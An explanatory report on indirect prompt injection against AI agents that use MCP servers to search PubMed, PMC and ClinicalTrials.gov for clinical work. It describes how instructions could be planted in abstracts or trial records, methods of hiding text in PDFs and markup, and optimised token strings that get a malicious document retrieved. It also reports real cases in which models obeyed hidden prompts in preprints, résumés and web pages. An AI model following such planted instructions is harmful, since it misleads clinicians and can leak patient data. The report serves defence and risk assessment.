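# AI agents reading PubMed and trial registries through the Model Context Protocol: prompt injection and access control

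## How does an AI agent search PubMed and trial registries through MCP?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools in several steps to finish a task. In medicine and biology, agents now search PubMed for journal abstracts, PubMed Central for full articles and ClinicalTrials.gov for clinical studies. Many connect to these public databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. MCP gives AI applications one message format for reaching outside tools and data, so developers don't have to write a separate integration for each pairing of application and database. Its use has grown fast, and the July 2026 announcement of the current version reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

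This arrangement has an inherent security problem because the user's request and every search result go into the model's context, the text available to it at one time. Study sponsors, authors and publishers wrote those results. If a retrieved abstract contains a sentence phrased as a command, models sometimes mistake it for an instruction from the user.

### What the databases hold

The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the US National Institutes of Health, runs all three databases. PubMed holds citations and abstracts, but not the articles themselves. *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review that included a March 2026 search of PubMed, reports that the database holds more than 40 million citations and abstracts. An abstract's page may link to the full text at the publisher or in PubMed Central, according to the National Center for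 Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the NLM division that maintains PubMed.

PubMed Central, or PMC, is a free archive of 11.8 million full-text articles. Just over 3,000 journals deposit everything they publish there. It also includes authors' own manuscripts and some preprints, which have not yet gone through peer review.

Each record in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry describes a study, including the condition, treatment, sites, contacts, outcome measures, and the criteria a patient must meet to join. Sponsors write and submit these records. The registry held 593,334 studies on 10 July 2026, up from 492,685 in April 2024 (*Trends, Charts, and Maps*, the registry's statistics page). Only 79,112, or about 13%, had results posted, so for most studies the record is the sponsor's account of what it set out to do.

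Software could query these databases long before MCP. PubMed and PMC have the E-utilities, a set of NCBI web services. One of them, ESearch, takes a query and returns the identifiers of matching records; another, EFetch, returns the records. ClinicalTrials.gov has its own interface, API v2. An MCP server for any of these databases is a fairly thin layer over the existing interface. It accepts a request in MCP's format, converts it into a query the database accepts, and returns the results.

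### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as the Claude app. A server is a program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. A client is the part of the host that communicates with a server through MCP, and the host creates a separate client for each server. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The data that comes back is the tool result.

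Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The conversation stays with the host, which also combines the context from all its clients. Servers are therefore separated from each other, but the same model receives material from all of them through the host. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves the use of models and the management of context outside the standard, so the application's developer decides how the host handles that material.

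### The coordinator's question

A research coordinator at a Boston cancer centre might use an agent to find trials for a 58-year-old patient with metastatic breast cancer and a mutation in BRCA1, a gene involved in DNA repair. The coordinator asks which recruiting trials might accept the patient and what the published evidence shows about the treatments being tested. The host is connected to three servers: one for ClinicalTrials.gov, one for PubMed, and one that opens the patient's hospital record.

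The patient is invented, but the set-up is ordinary. Anthropic's *Using the ClinicalTrials.gov Connector in Claude* names research coordinators among the intended users and suggests a search for breast cancer trials that accept BRCA-positive candidates. ("Connector" is Anthropic's word for an MCP server that a user can attach to Claude.) Users can connect health records too. Anthropic's *PubMed*, the catalogue page for its PubMed connector, lists Flexpa as a related connector, which gathers a person's records from doctors and insurers. In January 2026 Anthropic also launched tools for hospitals, insurers and patients, described in its *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*.

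### One search, step by step

Before the model can call a tool, the host has to find out which tools are available. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts. The host shows these to the model, so the context contains outside text before anyone has run a search, though that text comes from operators whose servers the hospital chose to connect to.

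The model first requests the patient's record from the record server. The age, diagnosis, mutation and past treatments enter the model's context, along with whatever else the record contains.

Next it needs trials. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled": the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments, and the user does not have to name either. The best fit here is `search_by_eligibility`, one of six tools in the ClinicalTrials.gov connector. It filters by age and sex, and it can also search for keywords in the text of the inclusion and exclusion criteria. The client then sends a message like this one:

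```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_by_eligibility",
    "arguments": {
      "condition": "metastatic breast cancer",
      "age": 58,
      "sex": "female",
      "keywords": "BRCA1 mutation",
      "location": "Boston",
      "status": "recruiting"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
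      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "hospital-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The tool name is real and the message follows the current format, but the argument names are illustrative. The model filled in everything under `arguments` from the patient's record and the coordinator's question.

The host determines whether the coordinator sees this message before it is sent. The specification recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the arguments first to prevent malicious or accidental leaks of private data. Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, asks the user to approve each tool in a connector they have added. The user can grant approval once, for the conversation, for the project or globally. After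 a global approval, the application sends later calls without asking.

The server now checks the arguments, builds a query for API v2 and sends it to ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry returns the matching records, and the server wraps them up:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "(titles, sites and eligibility criteria, in the sponsors' words)"
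      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds that `text` field to the context, which puts text written by strangers alongside the user's instructions. This is harmless in a benign run, but an indirect prompt injection would enter the same way. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions placed in content that an AI system retrieves, written so that the system follows them. It is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't have to interact with the model, only to get the text into a record that the agent will later fetch.

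The message format does little to distinguish the two. Content can carry optional labels for its intended audience, priority and last modification time, but no label shows that a stranger wrote it. A server can also publish a schema for its output, and the client can check results against it. This works well for the specification's own example, a weather tool that returns the temperature as a number, because a number can't contain a command. Eligibility criteria are prose, so the schema can require a string, but any string will pass, including one that contains a command.

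The specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs" and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. It does not define what a sanitised abstract would look like, which is hard to do because ordinary medical text can also be phrased as commands. A trial's eligibility section, for example, consists mostly of sentences such as "exclude patients with prior platinum therapy".

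Three trials look promising, so the model calls `get_trial_details` for each, using the NCT number that identifies the study in the registry. According to the full records, all three test PARP inhibitors, drugs that block a DNA-repair enzyme. Through the PubMed connector, the model then searches for PARP inhibitors in BRCA-mutated breast cancer with `search_articles`, gets the abstracts with `get_article_metadata`, and gets the full text of two papers that are in PMC with `get_full_text_article`. Finally, it writes an answer that gives the three trials with their sites and contacts, the criteria that the coordinator still needs to check, and a summary of the evidence with references.

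In total, the agent makes nine calls to answer a single request, including the one to the patient's record. By the end, the coordinator's words are a tiny part of the context. Most of it is registry entries, abstracts and papers by people the coordinator has never met.

The coordinator never mentioned PARP inhibitors. The model found the term in the trial records and built its PubMed query from what they contained. The agent needs to act on retrieved text to do this job, so a defence cannot stop it from using that text. The defence has to let a drug name through and stop a command, even when both arrive in the same field of the same message.

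Failed calls also add text to the model's context. If an argument is invalid or the database behind the server fails, the server returns an error message in the same kind of result as a successful call. The specification recommends that the client pass this message to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again.

### Stateless requests

The `_meta` block in the request above is new. Through the November 2025 version, a client first connected to a server with a handshake, and over HTTP they could then use a shared session identifier to link later requests. The 28 July 2026 version, which the Model Context Protocol site lists as current, removes both the handshake and the session identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the result as a stateless protocol, in which each request carries everything the server needs to process it and the server must not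 rely on earlier requests.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires two `_meta` fields, the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The shortened example in the July release announcement omits both from its `_meta`, so a developer who copies it should expect an error. The Agentic AI Foundation's before-and-after comparison does include the protocol version. The client's name and version are recommended but optional, and the protocol does not verify them, so the specification warns implementers against basing security decisions on them.

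The main reason for the change was scale. Any copy of a server can now handle any request, so an operator can run many copies behind an ordinary load balancer. A server that needs to keep state between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. If a server needs more information during a call, it returns an `input_required` result, and the client repeats the request with the answers attached.

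The client must now put the method and the tool name in the HTTP headers. This may be the more useful change for a hospital, because a gateway at the edge of its network can allow or block a call by tool name without opening the message. The arguments normally stay in the body. A server can mark an argument to be copied into a header, but under the specification, it should not do this with personal data, such as a patient's mutation, because every intermediary can read the headers.

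"Stateless" describes only the traffic between client and server. The host's context still grows throughout the conversation, and it holds both the patient's record and the search results. Even after the change, a request has fields for the tool and its arguments but none for the reason for the call, so the ClinicalTrials.gov server receives the same message whether the model was prompted by the coordinator's question or by a sentence in an abstract.

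### Who runs the servers, and where the queries go

PubMed and the trial registry are each a single public database, but anyone can write an MCP server to search them. Three servers that people use are listed below. The tool names for the first two come from Anthropic's PubMed page and its registry page, *Clinical Trials*.

| Server | Run by | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed connector | Anthropic | Seven: `search_articles` and `find_related_articles` to find papers, `get_article_metadata` and `get_full_text_article` to read them, and three more that match citations, convert identifiers and check copyright |
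| Clinical Trials connector | deepsense.ai | Six: `search_trials`, `get_trial_details`, `search_by_eligibility`, `search_by_sponsor`, `search_investigators`, `analyze_endpoints` |
| pubmed-mcp-server | The user, or its developer's public host | Ten, including search, article metadata and full text |

A PubMed search through Anthropic's connector goes from the host to Anthropic's server and then to NCBI. Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector* lists the connector as Anthropic-managed and read-only, with the E-utilities underneath. In *Using the PubMed Connector in Claude*, Anthropic promises to use search queries only to retrieve articles and says that no patient data is accessible through the connector. The connector can't fetch patient data, but the model writes the query, and if the patient's record is in the context, details from it can end up in the search terms.

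deepsense.ai, an AI services company, lists the Clinical Trials connector among its own products in *MCP Connectors for Healthcare and Life Sciences Data Sources*, although the connector is also in Anthropic's catalogue and Anthropic wrote a tutorial for it. The company's documentation, *Clinical Trials Connector*, gives an address on deepsense.ai's domain for requests to the connector. The coordinator's search therefore reaches a private company's server before it reaches the government's. The search includes an age, a sex, a diagnosis, a mutation and a city, but no name.

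A user could easily miss this. Anthropic explains in *Connect Claude to your favorite apps* that outside developers build and maintain the connectors in its directory under their own terms and privacy policies. Users typically see those terms while signing in through OAuth, a standard way of granting an application access to an account, but the Clinical Trials connector has no sign-in. Even a security firm's catalogue is unclear on the point. In an August 2026 listing, Pluto Security tags the connector as built by Anthropic, but also warns that it sends data to outside companies and advises against entering health information without a written agreement. Pluto rates the risk as low, which seems fair for a pharmaceutical analyst looking up a competitor's trials, but less so for a coordinator with a patient's record open.

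With a community server, the user can often decide where the queries go. The developer cyanheads publishes *pubmed-mcp-server*, which users can run on their own machines to send searches directly to NCBI. The developer also offers a public host that passes searches on. The set of tools can vary too. The listing in *pubmed-mcp-server* has nine, while Claude Code Marketplaces' *Pubmed Mcp Server* had ten by June 2026 and also covered Europe PMC, a European literature archive. Other community servers have more than sixty tools, and some can write or delete as well as search.

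Universities also write such tools. *Clinicaltrials Gov Tools*, from Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, documents a tool that returns the full lists of a study's arms, sites and outcome measures. This makes the results more complete, but it also gives the model more text written by the sponsor.

An agent does not need an MCP server to run these searches. In Claude Science, the agent can write code that queries many public databases directly, once the user has approved the site.

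NLM does not seem to offer an MCP server. Searches for an official one return only third-party servers, and NLM's catalogue of 192 products and services has filters for APIs, apps, databases and datasets but none for MCP. NLM could still have a server listed under another heading or in an unannounced pilot. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, also notes that the servers in BioContextAI, a registry of MCP servers for biomedical research, often come from the project's contributors and not from the databases they connect to. For now, then, a hospital that wants its agents to search PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov over MCP has to trust an intermediary or run a server itself.

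## Who can write to these databases, and have instructions to AI been found there?

The coordinator's agent reads text from researchers, publishers and trial sponsors, who add it to each database by a different route. NLM decides which journals qualify, but it does not judge individual articles. Its staff check trial records for apparent errors but do not guarantee that what sponsors submit is accurate. Someone with a real paper or trial could therefore probably create a planted record, meaning an article, abstract or registry entry written or altered to influence AI systems. No confirmed case has turned up in PubMed, PMC or a trial registry, although people have hidden instructions to AI in preprints, résumés and web pages.

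### How an abstract gets into PubMed

A publisher cannot submit a journal to PubMed directly and has to apply to one of the three databases that feed it, according to *About NLM's Literature Databases* from the National Library of Medicine (NLM). The largest is MEDLINE, which holds citations and abstracts from peer-reviewed journals. The others are PMC and Bookshelf, an archive of books and reports. NLM selects whole journals, and its *Disclaimer* states that after accepting a publication, the library does not "review, evaluate, or judge the quality of individual articles". It relies on publishers to fix problems through corrections and retractions.

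Accepted publishers supply the records themselves. Under the rules in NCBI's *XML Help for PubMed Data Providers*, as of October 2024, the publisher puts the title, abstract, authors and other details into an XML file, a text file that labels each item, and uploads it through an account from NCBI. A loader collects new files five times a day from Monday to Saturday and once on Sunday, and the records should be in PubMed by the next day. On that timetable, anyone at NLM is unlikely to read an abstract before the public can.

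NLM requires records for letters, comments, errata and editorials on biomedical topics as well as for research papers, and even an erratum can have a line of text in its abstract field. Journals often publish letters without outside review, so it may be easier to place instructions to an AI in a letter than in a study. Most letters have no abstract, though, so an agent would usually have to open the full text to see the instructions.

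Since October 2016, publishers have also been able to change nearly every element of their citations at any time. The changes appear in PubMed the following day, according to NCBI's *Welcome to PubMed Data Management*. If a reader reports a suspicious sentence, NLM forwards the report to the publisher, who handles it on its own schedule. NLM can delete a record that breaks its rules but does not normally edit one. A hospital therefore needs to screen an abstract more than once, because the text could change between two searches.

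An author who wanted to plant an instruction in an abstract would have to get it past co-authors, editors and reviewers. An employee of the publisher, or someone who stole its password, could bypass them and alter many records in one upload.

### How full articles get into PMC

Most of the checking in PMC depends on who deposits the article. A journal that wants to deposit its own articles must first pass content and technical reviews, according to *PubMed, PubMed Central, and Medline*, a guide from the Public Knowledge Project, which makes journal-publishing software. A table from the NIH Library shows that the publisher then starts each deposit and approves it for processing and for display.

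Researchers can also deposit an accepted manuscript themselves if their funder requires free access. These manuscripts reach PubMed Central through the NIH Manuscript Submission system (NIHMS) or its European counterpart, Europe PMC Plus, and must include all the changes made in peer review. According to NCBI, anyone with an NIHMS account can start a submission, but an author of the paper must approve it, and the submission must report appropriate funding.

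Author manuscripts can bypass the National Library of Medicine's selection of journals. The library acknowledges that some come from publications it has not reviewed or that have not met its standards. The author also gives final approval for display, so a sentence added after peer review could go unnoticed unless somebody compared the deposited manuscript with the version the journal accepted.

Under a pilot that expanded in January 2023, PubMed Central accepts preprints from bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv and Research Square if they acknowledge direct NIH support or have an NIH-affiliated author. That condition should keep out most anonymous attackers, but it would not stop a funded researcher who wants to influence an AI system.

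### How a trial record gets into a registry

According to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*, studies generally go on the site when they begin, and the information is updated as they proceed. The sponsor or investigator enters the record in an online form with automated checks, and an NLM reviewer normally looks at it before it goes public.

NLM published the reviewers' checklist as *ClinicalTrials.gov Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018). Reviewers label some problems as major issues, which the sponsor must correct or address before the review can end, and others as advisory issues, which are suggestions. Most of the criteria concern clarity and consistency. For example, the age limits must match the eligibility criteria, and the recruitment status must fit the study dates.

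A few rules would incidentally hinder an attacker. Conditions and keywords may not contain verbs or take the form of sentences, which rules out most commands. The summary may not refer to outside documents, and links may not lead to sites whose main purpose is selling. NLM also prefers the third person throughout, but it treats this as a matter of style, and reviewers might not comment on every lapse.

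None of the 2018 registration criteria concerns text addressed to software. A reviewer would probably notice a crude command to an AI system, but one worded like an eligibility rule might get through more easily, since NLM's example of a well-formatted criterion, "Must be able to swallow tablets", is itself worded like an instruction.

NLM's review process cannot ensure that the information is "truthful and non-misleading", and staff do not verify its scientific validity. The sponsor or investigator is responsible for the safety, science and accuracy of the listed study. The US Food and Drug Administration may later send a preliminary notice over false or misleading trial information, as described in FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*. The possibility of a notice might deter a drug company with a reputation to protect. But agents could have been reading the record for months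 before it is sent, and it is unclear whether an instruction to an AI system would count as false information about a trial.

The European Union is stricter about drug trials. A sponsor enters a trial in the Clinical Trials Information System when applying for permission to run it, so national regulators and an ethics committee assess the protocol before the trial can start. They are checking the science and the risk to participants, though, and have no particular reason to look for text aimed at software.

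The World Health Organization's search portal imports its records from other registries, including ClinicalTrials.gov, and accepts no registrations directly. A planted sentence could therefore reach an agent through the portal even if the hospital had blocked the original source. If the sponsor corrected the original record, the sentence could remain in the portal until the next import.

### Which fields does the agent read?

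The agent in the coordinator's example would read most of the free text below. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of its records public, so anyone investigating a suspicious sentence could find out when it first appeared.

| Text | Who can change it after publication | What limits the wording |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed title, abstract and keywords | The publisher, with the change visible the next day | The journal's editing; NCBI validates the file format |
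| PMC full text | The publisher, by depositing updates; for a preprint, the authors, by posting a new version | Peer review, except for preprints and some letters and comments |
| Trial summary and detailed description | The sponsor or investigator, subject to NLM's review | Complete sentences, with no references to outside documents |
| Eligibility criteria | The sponsor or investigator, subject to NLM's review | A list of inclusion criteria and a list of exclusion criteria |
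| Outcome measures and descriptions of the treatment groups | The sponsor or investigator, subject to NLM's review | A specific measurement and time point for each outcome |
| Contacts and locations | The sponsor or investigator, subject to NLM's review | The full name of each facility, in a separate field |

Eligibility criteria are probably the most exposed of these fields, because the model has to read them closely and act on them. Each criterion can be worded in many ways, so ordinary database software can't reliably match a patient against them, which is a large part of why a hospital would want a language model for the job. Contact fields are short, but an agent may copy them straight into its answer, and the coordinator may then phone the number.

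### Hidden text in PDFs and visible text in abstracts

A PDF stores characters along with their position, colour and size. Software that extracts the text generally keeps only the characters, so white words on a white page are invisible to a person but look like any others to a language model. Tiny type has the same effect. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many other ways to hide text, including placing it beyond the edge of the page or underneath an image, and using fonts that draw the wrong shape for each character.

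Some of these methods work only on certain software. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, skipped text in a PDF layer that the author had switched off, but ChatGPT could read it. Two agents could therefore receive different text from the same paper.

PubMed's format makes it much harder to hide text from human readers. Publishers can format abstracts with bold, italics, underlining, subscripts, superscripts and MathML, a markup language for formulas. They have no setting for white or tiny text, so a person who opens the PubMed page should see the same words as the agent. The same is broadly true of registry fields.

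A record may still contain text that readers cannot see. MathML can set the colour and size of text, and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters. ClinicalTrials.gov supplies its longer fields in CommonMark, a simple markup format in which a comment would not appear on the finished page. NLM may well remove all of these, but the developer of an MCP server should still inspect the raw text.

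Public visibility also gives the coordinator limited protection, because it helps only if someone opens the record that contains the instruction. The coordinator reads the agent's answer and perhaps opens one or two of the records behind it.

The risk of hidden text in a PMC article falls somewhere between that of a PDF and that of an abstract. According to PubMed Central's *For Authors*, the archive stores articles in a standardised XML format, and NIHMS converts the files that authors upload. If a manuscript contained a sentence in white text, the conversion might drop it or make it visible to readers. However, many PMC articles also come with a PDF, and an agent that downloads it could pick up text that is not in the web version.

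### Hidden prompts in academic papers

The best-known cases come from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. In July 2025, after *Nikkei Asia* had reported on the practice, a psychologist at Yonsei University searched for more examples. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, describes 18 manuscripts that contained concealed instructions to AI reviewers, in white or microscopic text. Lin sorts them into four types:

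- **Positive review (10 papers):** a short command to review the paper favourably, in some cases without mentioning any weaknesses.
- **Accept paper (3):** a command to recommend acceptance because of the paper's supposed rigour and novelty.
- **Combined (2):** both of these commands together.
- **Detailed outline (3):** a plan for the whole review, with strengths to praise and a few minor, easily fixed faults to mention.

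Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defence because a neutral instruction would have caught those reviewers just as well, whereas all of these instructions favoured the author. Many were also nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another.

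Lin also ran the arXiv searches on four other preprint servers in mid-2025 and found no hidden prompts. These were bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, and SSRN and PsyArXiv, which serve the social sciences and psychology. Later articles repeat Lin's finding for bioRxiv and medRxiv. Google Scholar searches on 7 July 2025 found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers either.

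This is fairly weak evidence that the biomedical servers contained no instructions to AI. Lin searched for phrases about positive reviews, which would have missed instructions worded differently or written for another purpose. Lin calls the count of 18 a lower bound and points out that authors could remove an instruction after peer review.

Murray's results are consistent with that explanation. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers. When Murray later scanned the 3,257 accepted papers still listed, the software flagged only three, all of them false alarms. The authors may have removed the prompts from their final versions, or the software may have missed some. If authors usually do remove them, prompts aimed at reviewers should be rarer in PubMed and PMC, where most articles are final versions, than on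 a preprint server.

Hidden prompts in scholarly documents have had other purposes too. Murray collected 89 PDFs that contained them, mostly by searching Google for known phrases. They were 64 CVs, 22 preprints, two theses and a book chapter. One thesis contained an instruction that would ruin any AI summary, and the book chapter contained one for chatbots to credit a particular website. Murray also found hidden instructions on blogs and personal home pages, including one for the model to send its current data to an outside address and another to delete all data. Those two would be a greater risk to a hospital than a request for a favorable review.

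### Instructions that conference organisers added

Some conference organisers now use the same technique against reviewers. NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, bans reviewers from uploading papers to AI chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, directing any language model to include telltale phrases in its report.

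Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the instructions because converting a PDF to a Word document sometimes made them visible. Auer assumed that the paper's authors were cheating and first rejected it, then removed the flag after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own.

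The organisers of ICML 2026 had already done something similar, putting hidden instructions in every submission. They identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, so at least some chatbots had followed the instructions. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for violations of its policy. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers. Auer objects that such traps damage the trust that reviewing depends on.

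Auer's mistake is a warning for anyone who screens medical papers. Anyone who handles a file can add a hidden instruction, so finding one does not prove that the author put it there. In medical publishing, the publisher usually produces the final PDF and XML.

### Résumés and web pages

Job applications give a better idea of how common the practice can become when people have something to gain. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their software flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for hidden text that seemed intended to influence automated screening.

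Few of the flagged résumés contained a command. In one of the two datasets, 90.5% had only hidden content, such as lists of skills or invented experience, and in the other 95.7% did. Applicants were already hiding such content in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, because hidden keywords also worked on older software. Most of these cases are not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, since they contain no instructions, but Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly.

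The researchers describe 1% as a conservative lower bound, but the true figure could be lower or higher. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would reduce the share to about 0.9% if that rate held for all flagged résumés. The researchers also read 100 résumés that both detection methods had passed and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 1%, which would roughly double the share.

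In the dataset with the longer history, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Yet *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, describes the practice as fast-growing and reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025. That increase presumably refers to the estimated number of such résumés, which grew because hireEZ was receiving many more applications. Kingery also reports that some applicants may not have known that the templates they used contained hidden text.

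If hospitals start to rely on agents to choose trials, a sponsor that is struggling to recruit patients will have a reason to influence those agents through its trial record, much as a job applicant might hide keywords in a résumé. This would be riskier for the sponsor, because a trial record is public and names the sponsor, while a job application is private.

On the open web, explicit instructions are much rarer. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They call this widespread, though it comes to about eight pages per million. They looked for 3,963 known phrases and variants, which would have missed silent keyword-stuffing, the most common kind in résumés, so their rate is not directly comparable with the résumé rate.

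Their breakdown by origin is more relevant to PubMed. Website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves, often to confuse or turn away AI crawlers. Another 17.6% came from contributors of hosted material, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% from users' comments. NLM operates PubMed and the trial registry and has no apparent reason to sabotage its own readers, so the realistic concern is contributors rather than the operator.

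### No confirmed case in PubMed or a registry

Searches of the research literature on arXiv and in PMC found no confirmed case of instructions to AI planted in PubMed, PMC or any trial registry. Such searches could miss an incident known only from news coverage or a company's security logs, and nobody seems to have published a full scan of the databases for such instructions. It would make sense to check PMC for Lin's 18 manuscripts, all of which were on arXiv, one of the four servers that supply PMC with preprints. PMC could hold a copy of any that had NIH support and met the pilot's other conditions.

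A scan would also find innocent matches. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a study of simulated medical peer review, is available through PMC and quotes the instruction that its researchers hid in test manuscripts. The quotation is visible and has a scientific purpose, so the article is not a planted record. An agent that retrieves it still has to treat the instruction as a quotation, and a filter that searches for suspicious phrases may block a legitimate paper on this subject.

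Security audits can also be mistaken for reports of an attack. *clinicaltrials-database* (2026), by the software-security company Snyk, is an automated audit of an agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular job. Snyk gave the skill a medium-risk warning in April 2026 because it retrieves free text that outsiders have submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov, which the agent then uses to match patients and make decisions. The warning concerns the skill's exposure to this text, and Snyk did not report a planted record or an incident.

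Another auditor, Gen Agent Trust Hub, had rated a skill of the same name low risk in February. *clinicaltrials-database* (2026) notes the same exposure and adds that the script neither cleans the text nor marks it as coming from outside. The rating is low because the script can't change files or run commands. That is reasonable for the script alone, but in the coordinator's session the same model also has a patient's record in its context and other tools to call, so Snyk's rating seems more accurate.

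## How often is a planted instruction retrieved and obeyed?

A planted instruction can affect the coordinator's answer only if a search returns the record, the tool delivers the text containing the instruction to the model, and the model follows it. Researchers have mostly studied the last step, usually by giving the model a document that already contains the instruction. Models often obeyed in those tests, sometimes nearly every time. Nobody seems to have published a test of all three steps on PubMed or a trial registry.

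### How the stages combine

The chance that one search ends in an obeyed instruction is the product of three probabilities:

P(obeyed) = P(returned) × P(read, if returned) × P(followed, if read)

The table below works this through for two cases with invented numbers. The cases differ only in how often the search returns the planted record.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns the record | 5% | 100% |
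| Text reaches the model intact | 90% | 90% |
| Model follows it | 20% | 20% |
| **Obeyed in one search** | **0.9%** | **18%** |
| Obeyed at least once in 10 searches | 9% | 86% |
| Obeyed at least once in 100 searches | 60% | over 99.9% |

The last two rows use the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for one search and n is the number of searches. A hospital could run 100 searches in a morning, so a 0.9% risk that may be tolerable for one coordinator could be too high for the hospital.

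The formula assumes that the searches are independent, which is roughly true if 100 people ask 100 different questions. The assumption fails if one person repeats a question, because the database will return much the same records each time. Suppose 5% of questions about the common disease bring up the planted record and the other 95% never do. If someone asks one of these questions 100 times, the overall chance that the model obeys at least once is about 5%, not 60%. But if the question is one that brings up the planted record, the model will almost certainly obey at some point.

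An agent also runs several searches for a single request. The coordinator's agent made nine calls, so a planted record had more than one chance to enter the model's context. Once it is there, the model processes it again at every later step.

### Does the search return the record?

Many earlier experiments started with the malicious text already in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary search would retrieve such text. They used 11 public document collections, including 171,000 documents from a COVID-19 search test and a medical collection of 36,000. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

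Their systems used embedding search. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The systems convert the query in the same way and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

A bare instruction never reached the top five in any of the collections. Copying the query in front of it helped but was unreliable, working only about 20% of the time on one difficult collection. The researchers then wrote a program to find a better opening. It generates random strings of about ten tokens (words or parts of words), measures how close each one brings the document to the query, and draws the next batch mostly from the best. After at most 30 rounds, the best string goes in front of the instruction.

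Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven collections, including the medical one with 36,000 documents. The two hardest collections needed about 15 tokens, with success rates typically above 80%. Finding a token string for one query cost $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model.

The size of the collection had no visible effect, but queries with many good answers were harder to hijack. Chang and colleagues measure this competition as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document, a score that a planted document has to beat to enter the top five. The score averaged about 0.64 in the smaller medical collection, where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed.

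The researchers conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck for indirect prompt injection. This is convincing for the attacker they had in mind, but much less so if the attacker is a trial sponsor. Their test instruction told the model to answer "Yes" to any question, so it had no subject matter that a search could match. A sponsor's record of a breast cancer trial will come up in breast cancer searches whether or not its eligibility criteria contain a planted instruction.

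The optimised strings also depend on the attacker knowing or guessing which embedding model the target uses. Strings made for a small Qwen model brought up the document in only 10% of searches with OpenAI's model. Strings made for OpenAI's model worked better on other models, bringing up the document in an average of 74% of searches across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or that reorder the results, and they acknowledge that either could weaken the attack.

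### What carries over to PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov?

PubMed's relevance ranking differs in both respects. *Best Match* (2018), the paper that introduced the current system, describes two steps. The first scores records with BM25, a formula that gives a record more points the more often it contains the query's words and the rarer those words are in the database. The second reorders the top 500 with a machine-learning model.

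PubMed interprets a query before retrieving any records. According to McGill Library's *What is Automatic Term Mapping in PubMed?*, it looks for a matching heading in MeSH, the National Library of Medicine's controlled vocabulary, and also tries journal titles, authors and known phrases. It joins alternative readings of a term with OR and separate terms with AND, so a record must match at least one reading of every term to be a candidate for retrieval.

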